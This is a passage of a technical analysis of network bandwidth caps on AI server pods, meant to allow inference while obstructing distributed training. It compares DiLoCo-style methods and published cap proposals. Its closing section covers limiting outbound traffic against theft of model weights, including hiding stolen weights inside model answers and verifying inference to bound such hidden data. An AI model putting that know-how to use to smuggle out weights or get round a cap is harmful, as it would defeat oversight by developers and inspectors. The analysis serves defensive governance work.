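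Long sessions are harder to handle, because each one must return to the pod that holds its cache. In Yoon and Yu's simulations, the speed of the network between servers hardly mattered when every session stayed on the same decoding chips. But for 7.6 per cent of calls, the cache was still missing from those chips' memory. If the pod has another copy, on the prefill side or on a drive, it can fetch it over its internal links. Otherwise it must prefill the whole history again, which is about 60 times as many tokens as the new input. If that happened on all of those calls, the total number of tokens to prefill would rise more than fivefold.

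Drives inside the pod would prevent most of this if the caches are small. DeepSeek now keeps them for at least 72 hours. In early 2025, each of its servers handled about 39,600 input and output tokens per second. Storing the cache for all those tokens for 72 hours would take 720 TB per server with DeepSeek-V3, but only 9 TB with V4.1-Flash, which fits on a few ordinary drives.

A session can also move to another pod as text. A history of 66,700 tokens is 142 KB, while its cache in Llama 3.1 70B is 22 GB. Sending the text takes about a second at 1 Mb/s, but the receiving pod then has to repeat the prefill. That would take at least six seconds on four H100s at the speed Meta measured in training, compared with 0.18 seconds for a typical call that finds its cache. The delay would be tolerable for occasional moves, to balance the load or after a fault, but not for a move at every call.

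### Loading the weights

A pod must load the model before it can serve anything. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, and Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading it at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Loading it within an hour would require 1.8 Gb/s. Services normally reload a model in minutes, according to Zhong and colleagues. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, loading the model also exceeded a limit of 1 MB/s.

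The operator can reduce the number of loads over the uplink by sending the weights once for all the copies in a pod and storing them on drives inside the pod for restarts. New models and new versions still have to come from outside, and a pod that generates text for reinforcement learning needs updated weights much more often.

Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment with a physical switch that permits either the low rate or a normal one such as 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and security cameras could check the switch's position. The operator might be allowed to use the high rate once every 48 hours, for example. They do not specify how long each high-rate period would last. In an hour at full speed, a Llama pod could complete about 580 ordinary training steps, 2 per cent of the number it could complete in 48 hours without a limit. If the equipment instead closed the connection after 810 GB,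 the pod could receive one model or one set of gradients, which is enough for only one ordinary training step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention another remedy, applying the limit to the average over a long period. This lets the operator load a model quickly, but doesn't increase the total amount of data they can transfer. At an average of 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B once uses up 75 days' allowance, and at 1 MB/s it uses up more than nine days' allowance. An operator who changes models every week would need a higher average or a separate allowance for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest exceptions for rare bursts, which would work much like the switch.

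Their third suggestion is to check the content of the transfer as well as its size. The operator first sends the weights to a server that the inspectors trust. The server passes them on to the pod only after confirming that they are permitted, so the operator couldn't use the transfer to bring in gradients. The drawback is that the operator has to put the weights, its most valuable secret, on a machine that the inspectors must also trust.

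Network taps might achieve something similar without the operator handing over the weights. nacicankaya describes devices that copy the traffic between storage and chips and record only a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. If a pod reloads the same file, the fingerprints match, and inspectors know that nothing new has entered. If the fingerprint is new, inspectors know only that the file is different, so the operator would still have to show that the new weights came from a permitted source.

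Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data only into the pod, whereas pods that train together must both send and receive. Caches also move largely in one direction, since a pod that does only prefill sends them and one that does only decoding receives them. As a further safeguard, equipment could open the uplink in one direction at a time, which could allow these transfers and still obstruct training. A pod with a fast inward connection and a 1 Mb/s outward one could load Llama 3.1 405B in minutes, but would need 75 days to send one uncompressed set of gradients.

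## Training methods that send less

Researchers have cut the gradient traffic between copies of a model by exchanging updates less often and using fewer bits for each update. Published methods that do both send about a hundred to a few thousand times less data than ordinary data parallelism.

### One round of DiLoCo

Most of this work builds on a Google DeepMind method that was tested on small language models in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Each pod starts a round with the same shared weights and its own part of the training text. It trains alone for often 30 to 500 local steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. It then subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The difference contains one number per weight and represents everything the pod learned in that round.

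The pods average the differences between the old shared weights and their own updated weights. A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and applies it to the old shared weights, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every pod then starts the next round from the resulting weights. If each round had only one local step and both optimizers were plain gradient descent, this would be ordinary data parallelism.

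The saving follows from the rule for dense models. Let H be the number of local steps and q the number of bits per value. An update for P weights has Pq/8 bytes, and H steps take 6PbH/C seconds, where b is again the number of tokens a pod processes per step and C its operations per second. Each pod therefore sends

qC/(48bH) bytes per second.

With one step (H = 1) and 16 bits (q = 16), this expression equals the earlier C/(3b). DiLoCo therefore cuts traffic by a factor of H × 16/q, which is 500 for 500 steps at 16 bits and 400 for 100 steps at 4 bits.

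The drawback is that copies drift apart while they train separately. In the 2023 experiments, a model with 150 million weights, trained by eight workers with 500 local steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of text and computation. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Lengthening the rounds from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. These models had at most 400 million weights, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

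### Smaller and steadier exchanges

DiLoCo lowers average traffic but not peak traffic, because the pods still send a complete update at the end of each round and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The pods exchange a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule, continue training while the data travels, and send each value as a 4-bit number.

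A model with one billion weights, trained on 250 billion tokens with two copies and 100 local steps, reached a final loss of 2.45. Ordinary data parallelism reached the same loss with 400 times the traffic. With four billion weights, the loss was 2.26, against 2.25 for ordinary data parallelism. In simulations, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time fell from 2 Gb/s for a model with one billion weights to 1.1 Gb/s for one with 100 billion. Ordinary data parallelism needed about 390 Gb/s for the larger model.

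Sending the model in parts seems to matter for stability as well as for bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a model with 1.5 billion weights diverged within 900 steps when it used the overlap without splitting the model into parts. Changing the length of the rounds during training brings a smaller gain. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports 27 per cent fewer exchanges than DiLoCo in pretraining.

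The minimum number of bits per value that an update needs is still unclear. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) sent updates over a simulated long-distance fibre connection. A network with 22,000 weights, trained until it stopped improving, needed 5 bits per value. One bit was enough for a language model with 70 million weights, but only early in training, and partly because the one-bit code shrank each update, which happened to help. Reddy concludes that updates need between 1 and 5 bits per value.

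Rounding errors can also accumulate. In the tiny network, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 1.8 per cent after 40 rounds and by 86 per cent after 640. This increase disappeared when the central server updated its own copy with the same rounded values it sent out.

Another approach is to send only the largest values. In the tests of Streaming DiLoCo, dropping values did more harm than rounding them. SparseLoCo, a later method, avoids much of that harm with error feedback: each pod stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo for the largest run so far over the public internet. From every block of 4,096 values they sent the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to

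64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 = 0.22 bits per weight.

The reported compression of more than 146 times is relative to 32-bit values, so it is 73 times relative to the 16-bit gradients assumed here. With 30 local steps per round, total traffic falls by a factor of about 2,200.

### Recent runs

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest version, which lets pods train without waiting for one another. The model consists of 24 fragments, and at each step every pod sends one of them to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program averages the versions that arrive in time, applies the outer update and returns the fragment while the pods continue training. A pod that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later.

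This design was intended more to handle chip failures than to save bandwidth. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight decoupled pods spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can drop failed chips. Large developers therefore have a reason to adopt such methods even where they have fast networks.

The decoupled model with five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the ordinary model. With nine billion weights, the decoupled model scored 68.0 and the ordinary one 67.8. The nine-billion decoupled model was slightly worse on image benchmarks, at 55.3 against 56.2. Rounding updates to 4 bits raised the loss of a smaller model by only 0.09 per cent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent. Covenant-72B also used 2-bit values,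 but with error feedback, which probably makes a large difference.

In simulation, training the five-billion-parameter model across eight data centres at 95 per cent utilisation required 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit updates and 198 Gb/s with ordinary data parallelism, 236 times as much. The number of bytes sent differs by a factor of only 96 (24 × 4). The rest of the difference is probably because ordinary gradients can be sent only during the backward pass, while fragments can be sent all the time.

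The team also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-weight model on eight pods in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth was enough, and that training went more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer would in practice reserve bandwidth for a conventional run, and nobody had done so here. A more informative result is that the pods ran at about the same speed as when all eight were in one data centre. The paper reports speed for this test, but not the number of tokens or the quality of the model.

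Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Volunteers joined and left freely. An average of 17 contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. A round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, a run from 2024. The traffic figures count one outgoing update per exchange, averaged over the round.

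| Run | Weights | Tokens | Copies | Chip utilisation | Sent per copy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 82% | 3.6 MB/s | Below Llama 2 7B, which had twice the tokens |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 250 billion | 2 | 77% at 1 Gb/s (simulated) | 50 MB/s | Same loss as ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 95% at 0.84 Gb/s (simulated) | 105 MB/s with 4-bit updates | 0.3 points lower on text |
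| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions | 12 billion | not reported | 8 | About the same as in one data centre | 250 to 625 MB/s available | not reported |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average | 94.5% | 1.6 MB/s | Near Llama 2 70B, which had nearly twice the tokens |

Covenant-72B is harder to judge than Google's models, because nobody trained a model conventionally on the same text. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained on a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below Llama 2 70B's 84.3 and K2's 82.9. Both comparison models are old. The result shows that the method works at this size, but an efficiency loss of some tens of per cent could easily go unnoticed.

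Its participants received much more data than they sent. Each uploaded about 2 GB per round but had to download the updates of all the others, which came to 37 GB with 20 participants, or 29 MB/s on average. Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving, which would carry only about 1 GB out and 4.4 GB in during the 70 seconds. The participants probably had faster connections or moved some of the data while they were computing.

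### How much of the gap remains

In Covenant-72B, each group of eight GPUs trained on about 9,800 tokens per second. At the same utilization, each group could process three times as many tokens per second in prefill, or about 65 KB/s of text. During training, it sent data at 24 times that rate and received data at about 450 times that rate.

The gap is proportional to the number of weights, so it almost vanishes for small models. At the speeds assumed in the Streaming DiLoCo simulation, each copy of the one-billion-weight model sent 50 MB/s, while its chips could have processed about 30 MB/s of input text.

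Large models keep more of it. The next table applies each method's settings to the pods of 128 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B, with the same number of tokens per pod in each step. The last column compares the result with the 85 KB/s of prompts such a pod could take in.

| Method | Local steps | Bits per weight | Sent per pod | Multiple of prompt traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 16 | 130 GB/s | 1,500,000 |
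| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | 4 | 1.4 GB/s | 16,000 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 100 | 4 | 330 MB/s | 3,800 |
| DiLoCo (2023) | 500 | 16 | 260 MB/s | 3,100 |
| SparseLoCo, as in Covenant-72B | 30 | 0.22 | 59 MB/s | 700 |

These figures are calculations, and the quality of such a run is uncertain because the controlled comparisons above stop at nine billion weights and eight copies, whereas Meta used 128 copies. If each pod also had to download every other pod's update separately, as in Covenant-72B, it would receive 7.5 GB/s with SparseLoCo. A server that added up the updates first would avoid most of that traffic.

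### The cost of more copies and the scale of decentralised runs

In DiLoCo, unlike in ordinary data parallelism, splitting a batch over more copies changes the result, because each copy computes its local steps from a smaller share of the text. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that different pods' updates point in almost unrelated directions, so their average gets shorter as the number of pods grows. With 16 pods, averaging the lengths and the directions separately recovered much of the lost quality.

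Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further factor of eight has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times the computation of a central run to reach the same quality, and the 128 pods of the Llama cluster would need about 2.6 times as much. These figures are a long extrapolation from small experiments, and methods have improved since, but they suggest that runs with many pods would need substantially more computation.

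According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised training runs as of 29 December 2025 had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished later, took about 4.8 × 10^23 by the rule of six operations per weight per token, which is within the same range.

Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold, but Epoch AI did not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade. It considered training at frontier scale over the internet technically feasible, but thought volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. The thousandfold gap therefore reflects who has used these methods so far. A company or state that already owns many large pods would not face the same shortage.

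### Memory for a complete training copy

DiLoCo and its successors save bandwidth by letting each pod train alone for a while, so each pod must hold in memory everything that training needs. How To Scale Your Model counts ten bytes per weight for training with Adam. A common arrangement adds two bytes for the gradient and four for a more precise copy of the weight, for a total of 16 bytes per weight, compared with at most two for serving.

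Training Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bytes per weight takes 6.5 TB of memory, which fills 81 GPUs of 80 GB each. A single server with eight of those GPUs can serve the model at one byte per weight. That server could not be a DiLoCo pod for this model, however fast its uplink, because each pod must hold everything needed to train the full model.

DiLoCo itself adds to the memory requirement, because the pod also stores the last shared weights and the second optimizer's momentum. Douillard and colleagues count 20 bytes per weight, instead of the 12 they assume for ordinary training. But a pod needs this extra data only when it exchanges a part of the model, so it can keep it in its host computers' ordinary memory. In Streaming DiLoCo, this reduces the extra memory load on the chips to about 2 per cent for a model with 100 billion weights. Participants in Covenant-72B similarly moved optimizer data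 in and out of their GPUs between the two phases of a round.

The condition matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which have many weights relative to the arithmetic they need. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would take 26 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has just under 21 TB, although it could hold 25 serving copies at half a byte per weight. An optimizer such as Muon, which stores one average per weight instead of two, would reduce the training total to about 19 TB, which would fit in the rack.

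Pods can train a model without each holding a complete copy if they split the layers among themselves. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, did this with a model of 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that each GPU held only a few layers, and some had connections of 80 Mb/s (10 MB/s). No copy of the model had a single uplink, so this run has no bandwidth figure per copy to compare with the others.

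The GPUs had to pass on activations for every token, each 16 KB at four bytes per number. Pluralis designed the model so that all its activations lie in a small subspace, which let the GPUs send them at a hundredth of the size, about 164 bytes per token. That is still 77 times the size of the token. GPUs with the same layers also had to average their gradients, which Pluralis compressed by a factor of 64, from 800 MB to 12.5 MB for one layer. In earlier work, the company had found that an eight-billion-weight model of this design performed about as well as a standard one.

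### Reinforcement learning

Some training consists mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. The pods that write the answers run as they would when serving users. They send out text, and the only large transfer is the new weights they receive at intervals.

If a pod loads all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B's weights every ten minutes, it receives 1.35 GB/s on average. That is about a hundredth of the gradient traffic in ordinary training, but 16,000 times the prompt traffic. The pod still sends 17 KB/s of answers, plus a few bytes per token if it also returns each token's probability. Sending the pod each weight as half a byte would cut the incoming rate to 340 MB/s, and doing so once an hour instead of every ten minutes would cut it to 56 MB/s.

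Operators can choose fairly long intervals because the answers don't have to come from the latest weights. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the writing pods fall two to five training steps behind, so the pods can keep writing while new weights travel to them. The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on answers from more than 800 machines. The machines that wrote answers did about four times as much computation as the machines that trained the model.

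The writing pods need no optimizer data, so only the pods that compute gradients must hold a complete training copy. If one pod can compute all the gradients, no gradients cross any uplink.

### Adapters and synthetic data

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the updates far smaller. It leaves the original weights unchanged and, for each weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has 268 million weights, while a pair of thin matrices of rank 16 has 2 × 16 × 16,384 numbers, or about 524,000. For all the layers of Llama 3.1 405B, the thin matrices have roughly 620 million numbers in total and take up 1.2 GB, about 1/650 the size of the full weights.

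A pod that receives a new adapter every ten minutes takes in 2.1 MB/s, which is less than some serving pods receive in prompts from coding agents. Pods that train an adapter together also exchange much less data, because only the adapter has gradients. At the Llama cluster's pace of one step every 6.2 seconds, each pod would send about 0.2 GB/s without any of the methods described above. The optimizer's data shrink in the same proportion, so a training pod needs little more memory for weights than a serving pod. An adapter can change a finished model's behaviour, but developers don't use such small additions to train a large model from scratch.

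Generating synthetic data requires no transfer of weights after the first. A finished model writes text, and developers later train another model on it. At the decoding speed that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 128 GB300 chips could write 54 billion tokens a day, or a trillion in less than three weeks. They would send 1.3 MB/s, the same as if they were answering users, so no one could tell from traffic volume what the text is for. The later training run does produce gradient traffic if it uses more than one pod.

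### Which training the gap describes

The factor of a million holds for one kind of training, in which copies of a large model in many pods adjust all their weights together and exchange gradients at every step. Developers have trained most large models this way. With the low-communication methods above, training a model of Llama's size would still send hundreds to thousands of times as much data as the model would receive in prompts. For reinforcement learning, the gap depends on how often the writing pods receive new weights and whether these are full weights or adapters, and for synthetic data there is no gap.

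It also does not exist for training inside a single pod, where the only necessary incoming traffic is the training text. Computing power limits what one pod can do. Each of Meta's 128-GPU pods trained on 21,000 tokens per second, so one pod would need more than twenty years to train Llama 3.1 405B on 15 trillion tokens. The same pod could train a model with eight billion weights on that much text in about five months, or fine-tune the 405B model on a billion tokens in 13 hours.

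## Setting separate limits on a pod's uplink

A cap on each pod's uplink would restrict large training runs across pods while still allowing inference, and inspectors could check it. The operator keeps fast links inside the pod, so it can still serve a large model efficiently. All traffic into or out of the pod goes through one slow connection, which can carry prompts and answers but is far too slow for the gradients of a large training run. Inspectors confirm the speed of that connection and check that the pod has no others.

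### From the fixed set to the capped uplink

Kulp and colleagues proposed an early version, the "fixed set", in a 2024 RAND report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work. Each chip in a pod would have permission in advance to exchange data at full speed with the others, but only a slow connection to anything else. A secure hardware component would check these connections and disable the chips if someone changed their firmware or attached another chip.

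Chips in large clusters often break, so a fixed set of chips needs a secure way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also describe an "adjustable cap", in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator can change how many other chips each one may communicate with. Both ideas need features that current chips lack.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the network equipment. This works with existing chips, but inspectors need physical access to the data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits in the surrounding network as feasible in the near term.

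The speed of the slow connection matters more than where the limit is applied. Ansari mentions an idea from a US Commerce Department request for comment to allow less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised pod. If the limit were 1 GB/s per chip, a 128-chip pod could send 128 GB/s, almost exactly what each Llama pod needed for ordinary data parallelism.

Inspectors would have to find every hidden link, because one fast link per pod is enough to defeat the cap. A single 50 GB/s fibre can carry all of Llama 3.1 405B's gradients in 16 seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, random visits and checks on the suppliers of network equipment. They also suggest enclosing each pod in metal to block radio signals, since even a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone (about 500 Mb/s) could let a pod take part in training.

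Lucid Computing's 2026 design, *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, adds an inspection inside the servers. It also suggests that each side could build its own speed limiter and install the two in series. The uplink is then only as fast as the slower limiter, so neither side has to trust the other's.

### Two meanings of separate limits

"Separate limits" can mean different caps for different pods. The operator declares whether each pod is for serving or training. Serving pods get a low cap, while training pods get a higher one or none, along with closer supervision of what they train. An agreement that bans large training runs would put the low cap on every pod. Scher and Thiergart's switch between 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s allows a pod to change category in view of a camera.

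Separate limits can also mean different caps for the two directions of one serving pod. The inbound cap then depends on how fast the pod can process prompts (prefill), and the outbound cap on how fast it can generate answers (decoding), which is slower. Scher and Thiergart recommend this in principle and suggest, for example, a very low outbound cap for pods that generate long answers. But both they and Lucid Computing propose the same number for each direction.

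### Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart start from the 131 GB/s that each pod of 128 GPUs sent while training Llama 3.1 405B. They assume that a determined developer would exchange updates a hundred times less often, as in DiLoCo, and compress each update a hundredfold. The compression figure comes from CocktailSGD, a method that compressed gradients by a factor of 117 in fine-tuning. Together, the two changes reduce each pod's traffic to 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

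The same pod needs at most 85 KB/s for prompts, so the cap has to lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart choose 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This cap is about one and a half times what the prompts need and would slow the assumed training run by a factor of 105, close to their target of roughly 100. They call the cap illustrative and say the adjustment for low-communication training is a large source of error.

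The adjustment has held up fairly well. Multiplying two traffic reductions from separate experiments was a guess, but the combined factor of 10,000 is still larger than the 2,200 of Covenant-72B, which reduced traffic the most of the large runs described above.

Their pipeline estimate is less reassuring. They imagine 128 pods training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with activations of only 5,000 numbers. At 1 Mb/s, each pod can pass 12.5 tokens per second to the next, or 1,250 if the developer compresses the activations a hundredfold. They calculate that the compressed rate is about 2,000 times slower than the real Llama cluster's 2.6 million tokens per second.

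But even without a cap, a model 128 times as deep would train 128 times more slowly on the same chips, at about 21,000 tokens per second. The cap therefore slows training by a factor of only 17, or 34 if we also count the gradients that each pod has to send back to its neighbour. Without compression, that factor of 34 would be about 3,400. Nobody has shown hundredfold compression for a model of this size, though Pluralis achieved it for one with 7.5 billion weights. If it works at scale, a pipeline is a better way around this cap than DiLoCo.

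### Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s

Lucid Computing develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Its pod is a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion weights, of which 400 billion are active. In prefill, each token takes 800 billion operations, and the company calculates that the rack can process at most 450,000 tokens per second. In decoding, the rack can read all the weights from memory about 90 times per second, so with over 1,000 answers in progress it generates about 100,000 tokens per second.

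At four bytes per token, the incoming text is 1.8 MB/s. Web packaging raises this to 5–6 MB/s, and prompts with many images raise it to 30–60 MB/s. Answers need 1–2 MB/s, or about 10 MB/s if the pod returns embeddings. The company adds a safety factor of at least two and arrives at a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

A cap this high would not stop much training by itself, so the design adds other obstacles to it. The rack has 30.5 TB of memory in total, 13.5 TB of it on the chips. Training a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights, takes at least 480 TB, so one copy would need at least 16 racks, and activations would have to cross the uplinks between them. The design also routes every incoming message to a random pod. If only one pod in 16 holds the layers that need a particular activation, the developer has to send it 16 times on average to reach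 a suitable pod.

The estimated slowdown follows from these numbers. Without a cap, each rack would contribute 12,000 tokens per second to the training run. With 16 stages, each token crosses 15 boundaries twice. If the developer compresses each activation to 8 KB, the slowdown is

12,000 × 30 × 8,192 × 16 ÷ 125,000,000,

or about 370, which the company rounds down to a minimum of 350. Less generous assumptions give 1,500 to 8,000. At the minimum, a run that would normally take 32,000 GPUs three months would take 720,000 GPUs about four years.

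These figures need independent checking. An AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude produced the analysis, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. One input looks wrong. The prefill calculation assumes that each chip performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, half its peak, but SemiAnalysis lists that as the full eight-bit speed of the newer GB300. The tool probably used a headline figure that assumes half the weights are zero. Correcting this would halve the reading speed, which doesn't harm the proposal. It would also halve the speed of training without a cap, which would reduce the slowdown from the cap to a factor of about 185.

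Most of the slowdown comes from the router. The cap alone causes a slowdown of about 25 times. An operator could avoid the router's part of the slowdown by placing pods with the same layers behind the same router, since any pod that a message reached would then be suitable. The design therefore requires auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. To restore the old grouping after each reshuffle, an operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move one rack's training data through its capped uplink.

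The protection is also weaker when the forbidden model is smaller. For a model with 12 trillion weights, only twice the size of the model being served, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times, or under 40 times with the corrected chip speed.

### Why the two caps differ a thousandfold

| Proposal | Pod | Model served | Reads / writes at most (tokens/s) | Cap per pod, each way | Cap per chip | Slowdown claimed |
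|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100 | 405 billion weights | 40,000 / 8,000 | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 7.8 kb/s (1 KB/s) | about 100 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 | 6 trillion weights, 400 billion active | 450,000 / 100,000 | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 14 Mb/s (1.7 MB/s) | at least 350 |

The caps differ by a factor of 1,000 per pod and almost 1,800 per chip. Faster hardware explains only part of the per-pod difference, since the newer rack reads 11 times as many tokens per second as the older pod. Counting four bytes per token instead of 17 bits nearly doubles the traffic, web packaging triples it, images multiply it by another 11, and the larger safety margin adds a factor of 1.4. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 1,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype used a limit between the two caps, 1 MB/s.

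The operator can avoid the packaging and the longer encoding, and the parties to an agreement can decide whether to allow images. For text alone, at 17 bits per token and with Scher and Thiergart's margin, the newer rack would need a cap of about 11 Mb/s, about one-ninetieth of the company's figure.

It is still far more than 1 Mb/s. A 1 Mb/s limit would throttle the newer rack even with the most compact simple encoding, which uses 17 bits per token. At that size, 450,000 tokens per second take 7.7 Mb/s, so a 1 Mb/s uplink would let in about 59,000 tokens per second. That is 13 per cent of what the rack could read, or 26 per cent with the corrected chip speed. The limit would also slow the rack's answers, since 100,000 tokens per second need 1.7 Mb/s.

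The right cap depends on the model as well as the chips, because a pod reads faster when the model has fewer active weights. If the same rack served a model with 8 billion active weights at half of its real eight-bit speed, it could read about 11 million tokens per second. At 17 bits each, those tokens would need 190 Mb/s. With the company's allowance for packaging, they would need slightly more than its full 1 Gb/s, not counting images.

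An operator could therefore ask for a loose cap by claiming to serve a small model, and then use the bandwidth to train a large one. Scher and Thiergart would address this by making the pods smaller when an operator wants higher throughput. A model with few weights doesn't need a whole rack, and a pod of eight chips would read only a ninth as much as a whole rack.

An agreement that set a fixed limit in megabits would soon either obstruct legitimate services or let training through. It would be safer to agree on a method for calculating the limit and reapply it for each new generation of chips and models. Lucid Computing also recommends this and gives formulas for it.

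### Training a model that fits in one pod

Both proposals allow training inside a pod, but their effects differ when several pods each hold a complete training copy. Llama 3.1 405B needs 6.5 TB for training, so a GB200 rack can hold it easily. The table compares each method's traffic with each proposal's cap. It assumes that each chip in a rack performs 2,000 trillion operations per second during training, and that every pod receives no more than it sends.

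| Training method | Slowdown of 128 H100s at 1 Mb/s | Slowdown of 72 GB200s at 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1,000,000 | 2,900 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 11,000 | 30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 2,600 | 7 |
| SparseLoCo, as in Covenant-72B | 470 | 1.3 |

The 1 Mb/s cap would make all of these methods impractical. The 1 Gb/s cap would hardly affect SparseLoCo if a central server could add up the updates and return a result as small as a single update. But if each of twenty racks had to download every other rack's update, as in Covenant-72B, the same cap would slow training by a factor of about 25.

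The random router doesn't help here. Every pod needs the same average, so a message containing part of it is useful to whichever pod receives it. Lucid Computing states that its estimates cover only models larger than those the pods serve, but it also writes that the cap and router deny smaller runs "any efficient multi-pod scale-out". The table contradicts this for models that fit in a rack. At the company's assumed eight bytes per weight, the largest such model would have about 3.8 trillion weights.

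### A lower limit on what leaves the pod

Lowering only the outbound cap would close much of this opening. Pods that exchange gradients have to send about as much as they receive, so the slower direction limits the speed of the exchange. Serving pods usually send much less than they receive.

The company estimates that text answers from the newer rack use at most 2 MB/s. Doubling that for safety gives an outbound cap of 4 MB/s, or 32 Mb/s, about a thirtieth of the proposed cap. Prompts would be unaffected, but a rack using SparseLoCo would slow down by a factor of about 42 instead of 1.3. For the model with 60 trillion weights, the outbound cap alone would slow the pipeline by a factor of about 740, or 370 with the corrected chip speed. That is as much as the company hoped to get from its cap and router together, and it doesn't depend on how the operator arranges the pods.

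The outbound cap does not limit inbound transfers. In reinforcement learning, pods send text and receive new weights. At half a byte per weight, a pod could receive a new version of the 6-trillion-weight model every 6.7 hours under a 1 Gb/s inbound cap, but only about every nine months under a 1 Mb/s cap. An agreement meant to restrict reinforcement learning would therefore need a tight inbound cap too.

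### Outbound limits against the theft of weights

Some AI companies have their own reason to limit outbound traffic. Model weights are very large, so a limit would slow a thief who had broken into the servers and was trying to copy the weights out. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes limiting the total data that leaves a data centre. This total includes the model's answers but not the prompts, which only travel inward. The operator can compress the answers using a weaker model that it wouldn't mind losing.

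Whether an uplink limit works depends on how many answers a model writes in its lifetime. In Greenblatt's example, a future model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on earth, about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the answers take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights. At 17 bits per token they would take up 1,700 TB, and a thief could hide up to 17 copies of the weights in that volume. An experiment with small models compressed text to less than one bit per token, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

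DeepSeek's service shows how hard this is for a smaller model with many users. It produced 168 billion output tokens in one day, which take up 357 GB at 17 bits each. The model's weights take up 671 GB at one byte each, so the service's answers would add up to the same amount of data in less than two days. At 0.1 bits per token, that would take about 320 days.

Greenblatt gave the idea a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence. A thief would probably have to hide the weights in real answers without spoiling the answers, so only a small part of the traffic could carry stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) builds on this point by estimating how likely it is that the declared model produced each token without tampering, then using those estimates to calculate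 an upper bound on how much hidden data the answers can carry.

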